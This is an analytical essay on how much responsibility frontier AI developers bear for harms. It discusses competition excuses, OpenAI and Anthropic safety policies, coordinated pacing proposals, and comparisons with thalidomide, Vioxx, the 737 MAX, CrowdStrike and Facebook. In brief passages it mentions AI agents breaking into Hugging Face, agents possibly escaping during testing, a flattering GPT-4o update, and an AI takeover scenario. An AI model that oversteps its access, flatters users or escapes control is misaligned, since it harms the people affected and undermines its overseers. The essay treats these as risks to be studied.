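If a pensioner loses her savings to a scam that a chatbot wrote, the chatbot's developer is only one of several parties that could have prevented the loss. The scammer chose to rob her, her bank could have delayed the payment, and the government could have required stronger safeguards. Anyone who thinks the developer bears a special responsibility has to explain how it differs from the others.

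### What sets the developer apart?

The most obvious difference between the developer and others involved is that, until a model is out, the developer controls when to release it, who can use it and whether anyone can download the weights. Control alone isn't enough to create a special responsibility, though. A chip maker could also stop a release by refusing to sell the chips, but few people would blame it for a chatbot's bad advice.

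Another difficulty is that developers can't predict what a machine-learning system will do, so perhaps they don't control it in the way that responsibility requires. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) replies that developers still control which precautions they take. It also distinguishes being accountable for an event, which means owing others an explanation, from being to blame for it. OpenAI owed Hugging Face an explanation for the July 2026 break-in simply because its own agents did it. OpenAI is to blame only if it could reasonably have foreseen something of the kind and had a way to prevent it. The warnings its staff had in May and early July suggest that it could have foreseen this.

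Developers know things that outsiders don't, such as how the model failed in their own tests, so they have a duty to warn people about those failures. Their duty to test has to depend on what they could find out with reasonable effort, rather than on what they already know. Otherwise, they could reduce that duty by learning less.

Fixing a fault at its source is often cheapest. Suppose a safeguard would cost a developer $5 million, and without it 800 million users would each have to take a minute to check the chatbot's answers. Their checks would take more than 13 million hours in total, worth about $133 million at $10 an hour, and many users couldn't do the check at all. But the developer isn't always in the best position to stop a harm. A scam email can look just like an honest one, and a bank that sees a pensioner sending her savings to a new account has better evidence that something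 is wrong.

Profit is a weaker reason to expect more care from developers. A charity that gave away a model would have to test it as carefully as a company that profited from an equally dangerous one, and so would a company that lost money on every user. Profit is a better reason to make developers compensate victims, because it seems fair that a company that gains from a risky product should pay for the damage.

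### Does responsibility follow vulnerability?

The political philosopher Robert Goodin offers a way to connect these reasons in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He argues that special duties come from other people's vulnerability to our choices. Many people think these duties come instead from commitments we choose to make, such as promises and contracts. But on Goodin's view, even a promise binds us because somebody relies on it, and parents must look after their child, who never made any agreement with them, because the child's welfare depends on what they do. In general, the more vulnerable your interests are to my choices, the stronger my special responsibility to protect them.

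On this view, control and knowledge matter because they determine how much a developer's choices can affect people. The view also covers strangers, whom the comparison with trustees left out. The pensioner never relied on the developer, but she is vulnerable to its choice of safeguards and can't protect herself by closing an account.

Goodin's principle would be absurdly broad if responsibility did not come in degrees, since almost everyone is vulnerable to almost everyone else. A pedestrian is slightly vulnerable to each of thousands of drivers, while a person who confides in one chatbot every night is very vulnerable to the company that runs it. The principle also implies that a developer owes its users somewhat less if they can easily switch to an equally good alternative.

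*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* similarly bases the strength of the duty to users on what an assistant is for, how much it encourages them to disclose, and how long it is designed to keep them coming back. The maker of a companion chatbot therefore owes more care than the maker of a productivity tool. The duties also fall on whoever has control. If a start-up builds the companion on another company's model and does its own monitoring, the start-up is responsible for monitoring it well.

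Douglas and his co-authors ask who decides to take a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. They draw on the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's classification of the possible answers, which applies to AI as follows.

| Relationship | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | Developer | User | User | A chatbot gives its user medical advice |
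| Negative externality | Developer | Developer | Third party | A scammer uses the model against a stranger |
| Guarantor | Developer | User | Developer | Microsoft promises to pay users' legal costs if its AI tools' output infringes copyright |
| Adjudicatory | Regulator | User | Third party | A regulator decides whether a company may sell the model |

The negative externality is the most worrying because it creates a moral hazard: a company will probably take more risks if it keeps the gains and somebody else suffers the losses. Microsoft's promise works the other way, since it moves the risk to the company that can reduce it. Actual releases are messier than the table. A developer makes money from its users as well as deciding for them, and the users make decisions of their own. Still, the three questions explain why a duty to bystanders can be stricter than one to users, who at least share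 in the benefits. (Douglas and his co-authors add that such duties help to keep dependence from becoming domination.)

### Whom do experts hold responsible?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which developers and governments scored about equally high for responsibility, used the Delphi method. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds, so that they can reconsider. The survey ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three. Each expert rated seven kinds of actor, but only on the risks they knew about.

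The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within a point of the median and more than 60% matched it exactly. The ratings for general-purpose developers, nearly all 4 or 5 out of 5, met that standard on most risks. The experts gave the public much lower ratings, although they considered the public and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that the public lacks "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

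The ratings are not shares of a fixed total, so a high rating for governments doesn't lower the one for developers. But they are hard to interpret as moral judgments. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence and asked for a single number, so an expert who gave developers a 5 may have meant that they ought to fix the problem, or only that they could. The panel was also not a neutral sample. About 79% came from Europe or North America, people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and only nine said that they worked for a frontier AI company. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect a lot from developers, but it can't show that this expectation is justified.

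### How much responsibility belongs to everyone else?

The scammer deserves most of the blame for the pensioner's loss, but the developer may still share some of it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) divides responsibility into layers for those who build, deploy and use a model, and argues that a user's misuse affects how much responsibility the others have without removing it. This seems right. A hotel that gives a master key to anyone who asks is partly responsible for the burglaries that follow, even though it doesn't know who will commit them. It would be much less responsible if the burglars had picked the locks. Similarly, a developer has a better defence if an attacker spent weeks defeating good safeguards than if the attacker simply asked for help. The developer also has less of a defence when the user is a teenager in a crisis, who doesn't choose to be harmed in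 the way that a fraudster chooses to steal.

Another objection is that nobody in particular releases a model. Hundreds of employees each contribute a part, and other firms supply the data and the chips. *The Conscience Fallacy* suggests tracing responsibility back through all the people whose judgment shaped the model. That may be fair to them, but the Delphi researchers warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared among many people ends up with nobody. Companies can avoid this because they have people who make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations of its safety advisers, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. An engineer who wrote one piece of the training code bears much less responsibility than those leaders, though she should still speak up if she sees a danger.

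The objection is stronger for deployers, the businesses that build products on a model, because they often know much better than the developer how people will use it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records. The hospital knows that a missed allergy can kill, while the developer may know that the model tends to drop details from long documents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that no single party has all the relevant information, so putting the whole burden on one of them would make it liable for things it can't know or control. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that many uses of general-purpose models are hard or impossible for the developer to foresee.

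None of this justifies leaving the problem to deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had too little practical control to do it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* offers a better rule, which assigns each party the tasks it has enough information and capability to carry out, or much more than the other parties have. It also calls for developers to tell deployers and auditors what they need to know. The hospital should check the summaries, but it can check for missing details only if somebody tells it to look for them.

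| Party | What it should mainly answer for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Faults in the model itself, foreseeable misuse, and warnings to everyone who builds on it |
| Deployer | Testing and limiting the model for its particular use |
| User | Heeding warnings, and any deliberate harm to others |
| State | Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and making every developer comply |

The last row raises the objection that elected governments, rather than companies using their own moral judgment, should decide how much risk the public runs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and thinks its leaders already have too much power. But where the law sets no rules, a developer still has to decide whether to release a model, and releasing it is just as much a private decision about public risk as holding it back. Governments also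 depend on developers to tell them what the models can do. A company that respects democratic authority would disclose the risks, obey the rules and not lobby to weaken them for its own benefit. It would still owe people reasonable care where there are no rules.

### Does it matter that a rival would release anyway?

Developers can also offer the excuse that a less careful rival will release first if they hold back. This combines a factual claim about what the rival would do with a moral claim that this would excuse the developer's own release.

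The factual claim holds only if there is a reckless rival and the developer's release reduces the harm the rival does, instead of adding to it. Suppose 100 million people use a rival's chatbot, which seriously harms three users in a million. A more careful developer has a chatbot that would harm one in a million.

| What the careful developer does | Victims of its model | Victims of the rival's model | Total |
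|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Releases, and 50 million of the rival's users switch | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Releases, and attracts 50 million new users instead | 50 | 300 | 350 |

The release prevents 100 cases of harm if users switch and causes 50 if they don't. Other kinds of harm work differently. A hacker will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, so adding a well-guarded one won't make him less dangerous. If AI agents might escape during testing or use, each additional developer running them adds a separate risk.

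Developers who cite competition as a reason not to delay a release tend to compare releasing the model now with never releasing it. Usually the choice is between now and a few weeks from now, and a rival can't take over the market during a few weeks of further testing. OpenAI delayed its Astra model after the Hugging Face break-in and is still one of the leading developers. A developer also can't treat its rivals' haste as a given, because its own releases are part of the reason they hurry.

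Suppose it is true that another developer would release a similar system anyway. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, an unemployed chemist called George is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Someone who cares only about outcomes will tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooks the importance of George doing the work himself. Most of us also reject a thief's excuse that somebody else would have stolen the unlocked bicycle.

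Replaceability is easier to defend as a claim about total harm than as a justification to a particular victim. In the table's second row, some of the 50 people whom the careful developer harms would not have been harmed by the rival's chatbot. The developer can justify itself to them by saying that switching cut their risk from three in a million to one in a million. It can't say this to bystanders who were at no risk before, or to new users who would otherwise not have used a chatbot.

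A developer is less to blame if it has good evidence that a rival would have released a system anyway and that its own release left people safer. But this excuses it only from precautions that competition made too burdensome. A developer isn't morally excused from running a two-day safety test because a competitor, or even the whole industry, skips it. Courts needn't accept industry-wide practice as a legal excuse either.

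### What have OpenAI and Anthropic promised?

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) includes a version of the competitive excuse, saying that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report, quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

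This is better than the usual excuse, because a rival must actually have released something. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and being more protective than a reckless company is a low standard. If several developers had such a clause, each could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the next most careful developer, and no single step would have to look like a meaningful increase in risk. OpenAI now publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, and says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

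Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

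Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe, though it says this situation "has not yet arisen". It still promises to delay in two cases. If it is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are containing the risk, it will delay until it can do so at least as well.

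Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careful and another isn't, which may well be the most likely case. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't adopt similar ones, but accepts that it had given people the impression of a firmer promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust. He has a point, because a promise to stop is most useful when competition makes stopping hard, and Anthropic no longer wants to be bound by it then.

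### Could developers slow down together?

If no developer would achieve anything by stopping alone, the public is vulnerable to what developers do as a group. Goodin extends his principle to such cases, arguing that the group's members have a responsibility to organise a joint scheme that protects people, and then to do their part in it. Competitive pressure may therefore excuse a developer for not stopping alone, but it also gives the developer a duty to seek an agreement.

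Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. A promise to slow down if the other side does is then worthless without enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it. But perhaps each company would prefer to slow down as long as the rest did. In that case they mainly need a way to check on one another, and conditional promises like Anthropic's have a better chance of working.

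On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary.

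Some elected officials want the companies to act without waiting for the federal government. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Their request weakens the argument that companies should leave the whole question to governments.

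Anthropic's chief executive made more detailed proposals in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and isn't fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He wants laws requiring frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and have evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Rules like these would remove much of the covered companies' excuse that they have to keep up with one another, but those companies could still point to competitors in countries that didn't adopt the rules.

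On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. An agreement still needs some measure that rivals can check, and nobody has yet found one they all accept.

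When Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September, Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. By December, however, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described an unfriendly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

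The charge fits some of the proposals better than others. Risk assessments and outside tests could well protect Anthropic, because they cost a small company a larger share of its budget. The 60-to-90-day wait would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, which currently include Anthropic. Anthropic recommends in its own policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary compliance work. That would answer part of Sacks's objection, although Anthropic would still have helped write the rules for its competitors.

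## What do other widely used technologies show?

Makers of medicines and aircraft already work under rules much like those Amodei wants for frontier developers, with compulsory tests and a government agency that can refuse permission. Companies that send out software updates or run social networks have mostly decided for themselves what to release. Both arrangements have sometimes failed badly. Thalidomide, Vioxx, the Boeing 737 MAX, the CrowdStrike outage and Facebook's role in Myanmar are famous because so much went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often such products cause disasters. They are more useful for studying how people checking for a fault miss it, and how long it then takes to stop.

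### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Chemie Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. Because it also relieved nausea, doctors began giving it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It went on sale in 46 countries, with advertisements calling it completely safe (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Doctors also handed out free samples, so nobody knows how many women took it. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, most often of the arms and legs.

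People still dispute what testing Grünenthal did on thalidomide, though the company says it met the standards of the time. Drug testers then relied on mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, so even a diligent company might have missed the danger. But patients began reporting nerve damage soon after the launch. In 1961 two doctors working separately, Lenz in Germany and McBride in Australia, identified the drug as the cause of the birth defects. It left the British market that November and most others by 1962, and the wave of malformations ended. Withdrawal came too late for any child whose mother had already taken thalidomide between about the 20th and 36th day after conception, when it does its damage. Some women don't yet know they are pregnant at that stage.

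The United States largely escaped the harm thalidomide caused. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes how Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, refused to approve the drug despite constant pressure from the company applying to sell it. She thought the evidence of safety was inadequate, and she held out for about a year before anyone established the link to birth defects. She had little legal backing, because the 1938 rules let a manufacturer start selling a drug if the agency didn't act within 60 days. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains this rule. The company had also supplied thalidomide to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and 17 babies were born with deformities in the United States as a result.

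In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to get FDA approval before selling a new drug. Manufacturers also had to prove in well-controlled studies that a drug worked, obtain informed consent from the people they tested it on, and report serious side effects after launch.

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, went through this stricter system and still did great harm. The FDA approved it in May 1999 after a six-month priority review, because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the US Senate in 2004 that the studies before approval had included about 5,000 patients taking Vioxx and had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. More than 80 million people went on to use it (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*).

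Even a trial of 5,000 people, which is large for medicine, is small compared with Vioxx's 80 million users. If none of the 5,000 suffers a particular harm, the rule of three still allows a rate of 3 in 5,000, which would mean 48,000 cases among those users. An increase in heart attacks is even harder to detect, because some patients have them anyway. Suppose eight in every 1,000 patients have one in a normal year, and the 5,000 took the drug for six months on average. About 20 would have had a heart attack without it. If the drug raised the risk by a third, the number would be about 27, but chance alone can easily move a count of 20 up or down by four or five. Trials are also short and leave out many kinds of patient, as *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* points out, so they can miss harms that are slow to appear.

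The first warning came within months, from a trial called VIGOR, in which Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. By November 1999, according to *Don't sell out safety*, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or developed serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. But VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients with untreated arthritis would have been in pain and dropped out. The difference might have arisen because naproxen protected patients' hearts, and not because Vioxx harmed them. The FDA added the findings to the drug's label in April 2002 and looked to Merck's placebo-controlled trials to settle whether Vioxx was harmful. In September 2004, one of those trials showed that it was. Among about 2,600 patients, 45 on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 25 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within days.

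Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Two of Merck's trials had found that high doses multiplied the risk of a heart attack by five and standard doses by two, and they applied those increases to 107 million prescriptions. In their own study of patients in California, the risk was only 3 times as high at high doses and 1.23 times as high at standard ones. The same calculation with those figures gives roughly a third as many cases, which is still more than 30,000. The California figures are imprecise because few of the patients took Vioxx.

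Thalidomide's injuries were so unusual that two doctors could spot the pattern. A heart attack in a 70-year-old looks the same whether or not a painkiller caused it, so few doctors would think of reporting it. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that over 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. They asked whether British doctors' records could have revealed the danger of the painkiller Vioxx sooner. For each Vioxx user who had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure, they checked whether the patient was taking the drug in the three months beforehand, and compared this with earlier periods for the same patient. The first two years of records were enough to show the danger, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug.

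The researchers knew which drug and illness to look at, though. A regulator watching every drug for every illness would have to distinguish a signal like this from many false alarms. Records can also mislead, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives an example involving drugs of Vioxx's type. Doctors tended to prescribe them to people already prone to stomach bleeding, which could make the drugs appear to cause it. Companion chatbots may likewise appear to cause loneliness if lonely people are more likely to use them.

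After the Vioxx case, Congress passed a law in 2007 that let the FDA order further studies of approved drugs and required it to build a national system that uses health records to find drug risks. The agency launched that system, Sentinel, in 2008 (*Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes*).

Frontier developers share Merck's difficulty before launch, because a few thousand testers are too few to detect a small increase in a common problem. After launch, a company that hosts a chatbot has the advantage of being able to examine its conversations, while Merck never saw its patients. But a conversation rarely shows what happened to the user next, and linking chats to users' medical records would be a serious intrusion. Developers also have less time to gather evidence on each model. Vioxx stayed the same from 1999 to 2004, so all five years of evidence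 concerned one product, whereas a chatbot's developer would probably replace the model several times in two years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines began flying Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. On 29 October 2018, after a false reading, MCAS repeatedly forced down the nose of a Lion Air plane until it crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

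The MAX had gone through years of testing and official certification. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, delegates much of this work to employees of the manufacturer, who act on its behalf but are paid by the company. The FAA has a sensible reason to delegate, since Boeing's engineers know more about a new Boeing than anyone at the agency. A committee of the House of Representatives investigated the crashes and reported in September 2020 that the arrangement had created conflicts of interest. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA, airlines and pilots. It also described intense pressure to keep to the schedule and hold down costs, because Airbus had a competing plane. Boeing had assured airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a reason to play down anything that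 made the plane seem new.

Grounding an aircraft is easy once somebody decides to do it. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. It told pilots how to respond to the fault and let them keep flying the plane while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came just over four months after the first. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the United States did so on 13 March 2019, after many other countries. Fewer than 400 were in service, but they had carried millions of passengers. The FAA kept them grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

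*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) recommends aviation as a model for AI. Makers of aircraft software must document their development process so that authorities can audit it, and the paper argues that these requirements have helped innovation by clarifying who is liable for what. The Boeing 737 MAX is a reason to be careful about copying aviation's approach. Like Boeing's staff, a frontier developer's staff know its product best and depend on the company for their salaries. An outside assessor who sees only what the developer chooses to show is in much the same position as the FAA was with the MAX's MCAS software.

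The 737 MAX is less comparable to a language model when it comes to finding the cause of a failure. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and traced both crashes to one function of one program, which Boeing could then rewrite. Researchers can rarely point to the part of a language model that produced a piece of dangerous advice. What counts as a failure is also less settled for chatbots, because people disagree about how agreeable a chatbot should be, while they agree that a plane should not crash.

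### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike is a cybersecurity company whose Falcon program monitors its customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small update that made Windows crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In that time the update hit about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Many of these machines belonged to organisations that run critical services, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

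According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update consisted of patterns for Falcon to look for, written on a template with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In testing and in four earlier updates, the 21st field had contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon never needed to look for the missing value. One of the new patterns required a specific value in that field. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing value, and because it ran deep inside the operating system, Windows crashed too. The software that checked updates before release missed the problem because it was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be there.

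CrowdStrike already released new versions of its Falcon software in stages. It tested each version on its own computers, then released it to early adopters before offering it to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates about new threats skipped these stages because they had to keep up with attackers, and because the company trusted them after earlier ones had caused no trouble.

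Withdrawing the file protected only computers that had not yet received it. Machines that crash whenever they start can't easily download a correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The fault had been live for little more than an hour. Ten days later, on 29 July, about 99% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

CrowdStrike then extended staged rollout to its threat updates. Each update now goes first to a small group of machines, and then to a larger group only after the company has watched for problems for a while. Customers can also choose when to receive it. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the affected machines in July 2024 and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft now requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor them, according to its *The Windows Resiliency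 Initiative* (2025). Microsoft, whose platform these companies depend on, set this rule without any legislature being involved.

The CrowdStrike outage is the closest of these comparisons to an update of a hosted model, because the same fault reached millions of computers at once. Staged rollout works only if the first group reveals the problem. A crashing computer is impossible to overlook, but the first users of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update seemed to like it. CrowdStrike could also fix its fault permanently, and it says the same failure can no longer happen. A developer that trains an unwanted behavior out of a model can be less sure that further training won't bring it back.

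### Facebook in Myanmar

Mobile phones became affordable in Myanmar around 2014, and by 2018 Facebook had nearly 20 million users there, many of whom used little else online. Nationalists and members of the armed forces used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

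Nobody required Facebook to show that it could deal with hate speech in Burmese before millions of people in Myanmar joined. Reuters later reported that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. Local activists had been warning it for years. In 2018 Facebook commissioned an independent assessment from Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit consultancy, which found that a minority of users were exploiting the platform to incite violence. Facebook agreed that it had not been doing enough to prevent this. The consultancy also recognised that Facebook had done a lot for free expression in Myanmar, and concluded that the company could not resolve the country's human rights problems alone.

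Facebook could delete an account in seconds, but it did not remove Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's army, until August 2018, a year after the expulsions of the Rohingya began. The delay mattered because deleting a rumour does little to change the minds of people who already believe it. Facebook removed other military accounts and pages at the same time, and together they had almost 12 million followers.

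Facebook's effects are much harder to establish than Vioxx's. A drug company can compare patients who take a drug with patients who take a placebo, but researchers can't observe what would have happened in Myanmar in 2017 without Facebook. United Nations investigators called the company's response slow and ineffective, but said that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to violence still needed to be examined. Hatred of the Rohingya was much older than the platform. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access, violence in the same region drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. The army might well have carried out its 2017 campaign without Facebook.

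The uncertainty makes it hard to say how many deaths Facebook should answer for, but it doesn't excuse the lack of Burmese speakers, since the danger was foreseeable and hiring more of them would have been cheap for a company of its size. No new rule protected Myanmar's victims. The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to society each year and pay for independent audits, but it protects people in Europe.

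A chatbot's developer has a more direct part in what its users spread than Facebook had in Myanmar. Facebook's software chose which posts to promote, but people wrote them. A language model writes the text itself, and its developer can train it to refuse. However, activists and journalists could see much of the hatred on Facebook, while someone who has a chatbot write a thousand hateful messages may post them anywhere, and readers may never learn where they came from.

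### Which comparison fits which harm?

Kierans and colleagues report that some people think the controls used in dangerous industries would suit frontier AI with minor changes, while others want to match each legal tool to the kind of harm it handles best. Kierans and colleagues lean towards the second view. The cases here also support it, because a developer that copied the controls of only one industry would miss most of what can go wrong with a chatbot.

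| Harm from AI | Closest comparison | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use makes a common illness, such as depression, slightly more common | Vioxx | The product changes before long-term evidence arrives |
| An agent acts on false information and its user can't stop it in time | Boeing 737 MAX | Engineers can't list everything an agent might do |
| An update makes every copy behave badly | CrowdStrike | Users may not notice, or may like the change |
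| People use a model to spread hatred or lies | Facebook in Myanmar | The model writes the material |

Thalidomide is a comparison for harms to people who never chose to use a product, since mothers took the drug and their children were injured. None of the cases resembles a catastrophe caused by AI. For that, Kierans and colleagues compare a nuclear reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI system that pursues the wrong goals. They acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of such a disaster are less clear for AI. Researchers still disagree about whether and how a takeover would happen, whereas engineers can explain how a reactor core melts.

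### Can anyone test a product that has no single use?

Merck could concentrate its trials of Vioxx on osteoarthritis, acute pain and period pain, the uses for which the FDA approved it. People ask general-purpose models for help with tax returns, breakups and computer code, and no trial could cover everything they will ask. This is a good objection to requiring certification that a model is safe and effective in general.

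Medicines are more like models than the objection suggests, though. Grünenthal launched thalidomide as a sedative, and many children were born with severe injuries after their mothers took it for nausea during pregnancy. Doctors now use it successfully against leprosy and multiple myeloma, with schemes to make sure that patients aren't pregnant. In Brazil, some leprosy patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and more children have been born with the same injuries. Whether thalidomide or a chatbot is acceptable depends on who uses it and what for.

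A developer can also test for dangers that don't depend on the intended use. Kierans and colleagues argue that general-purpose models pose some risks through their capabilities, whatever anyone builds them for. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous even if the developer meant it for homework. The developer can test for a short list of grave dangers and for situations it knows from its own records to be common, such as users in a suicidal crisis. It will still miss harms that nobody thought of, so it also needs to monitor the model after release.

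### How much does it help to be able to withdraw a model?

A company can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, unlike a pill that a patient has already swallowed. This justifies less testing for minor faults than a drug would need. But withdrawal protects people only after somebody has noticed the fault and decided to act.

Suppose a fault seriously harms ten people a day, and the developer takes 100 days to notice it, five to decide what to do and one to withdraw the model. About 1,060 people will be seriously harmed. Withdrawing the model instantly would spare ten of them, while noticing the fault in half the time would spare 500.

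The delay came at a different stage in each case. Merck took Vioxx off the market within days once it had clear evidence of harm, but getting that evidence took five years. Investigators suspected the 737 MAX's software soon after the first crash, and the fatal delay was in deciding to ground the plane. CrowdStrike found the problem and withdrew its faulty update within 78 minutes, but its customers still spent days repairing the damage. A chatbot that reinforces delusions is more like Vioxx than CrowdStrike, because the harm is easy to mistake for something that would have happened anyway. Being able to withdraw the model quickly therefore offers much less protection than it seems to.

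### Do industries become careful only after disasters?

Safety laws for other widely used technologies have generally followed disasters. The American drug law of 1938 followed the deaths of more than 100 people from an untested medicine. Thalidomide led to another drug law in 1962, Vioxx to one in 2007, and the 737 MAX crashes to an aviation safety law in 2020. Someone might conclude that it is unrealistic to expect frontier developers to behave differently, or that lawmakers can't write good rules until they have learned from a disaster what to require.

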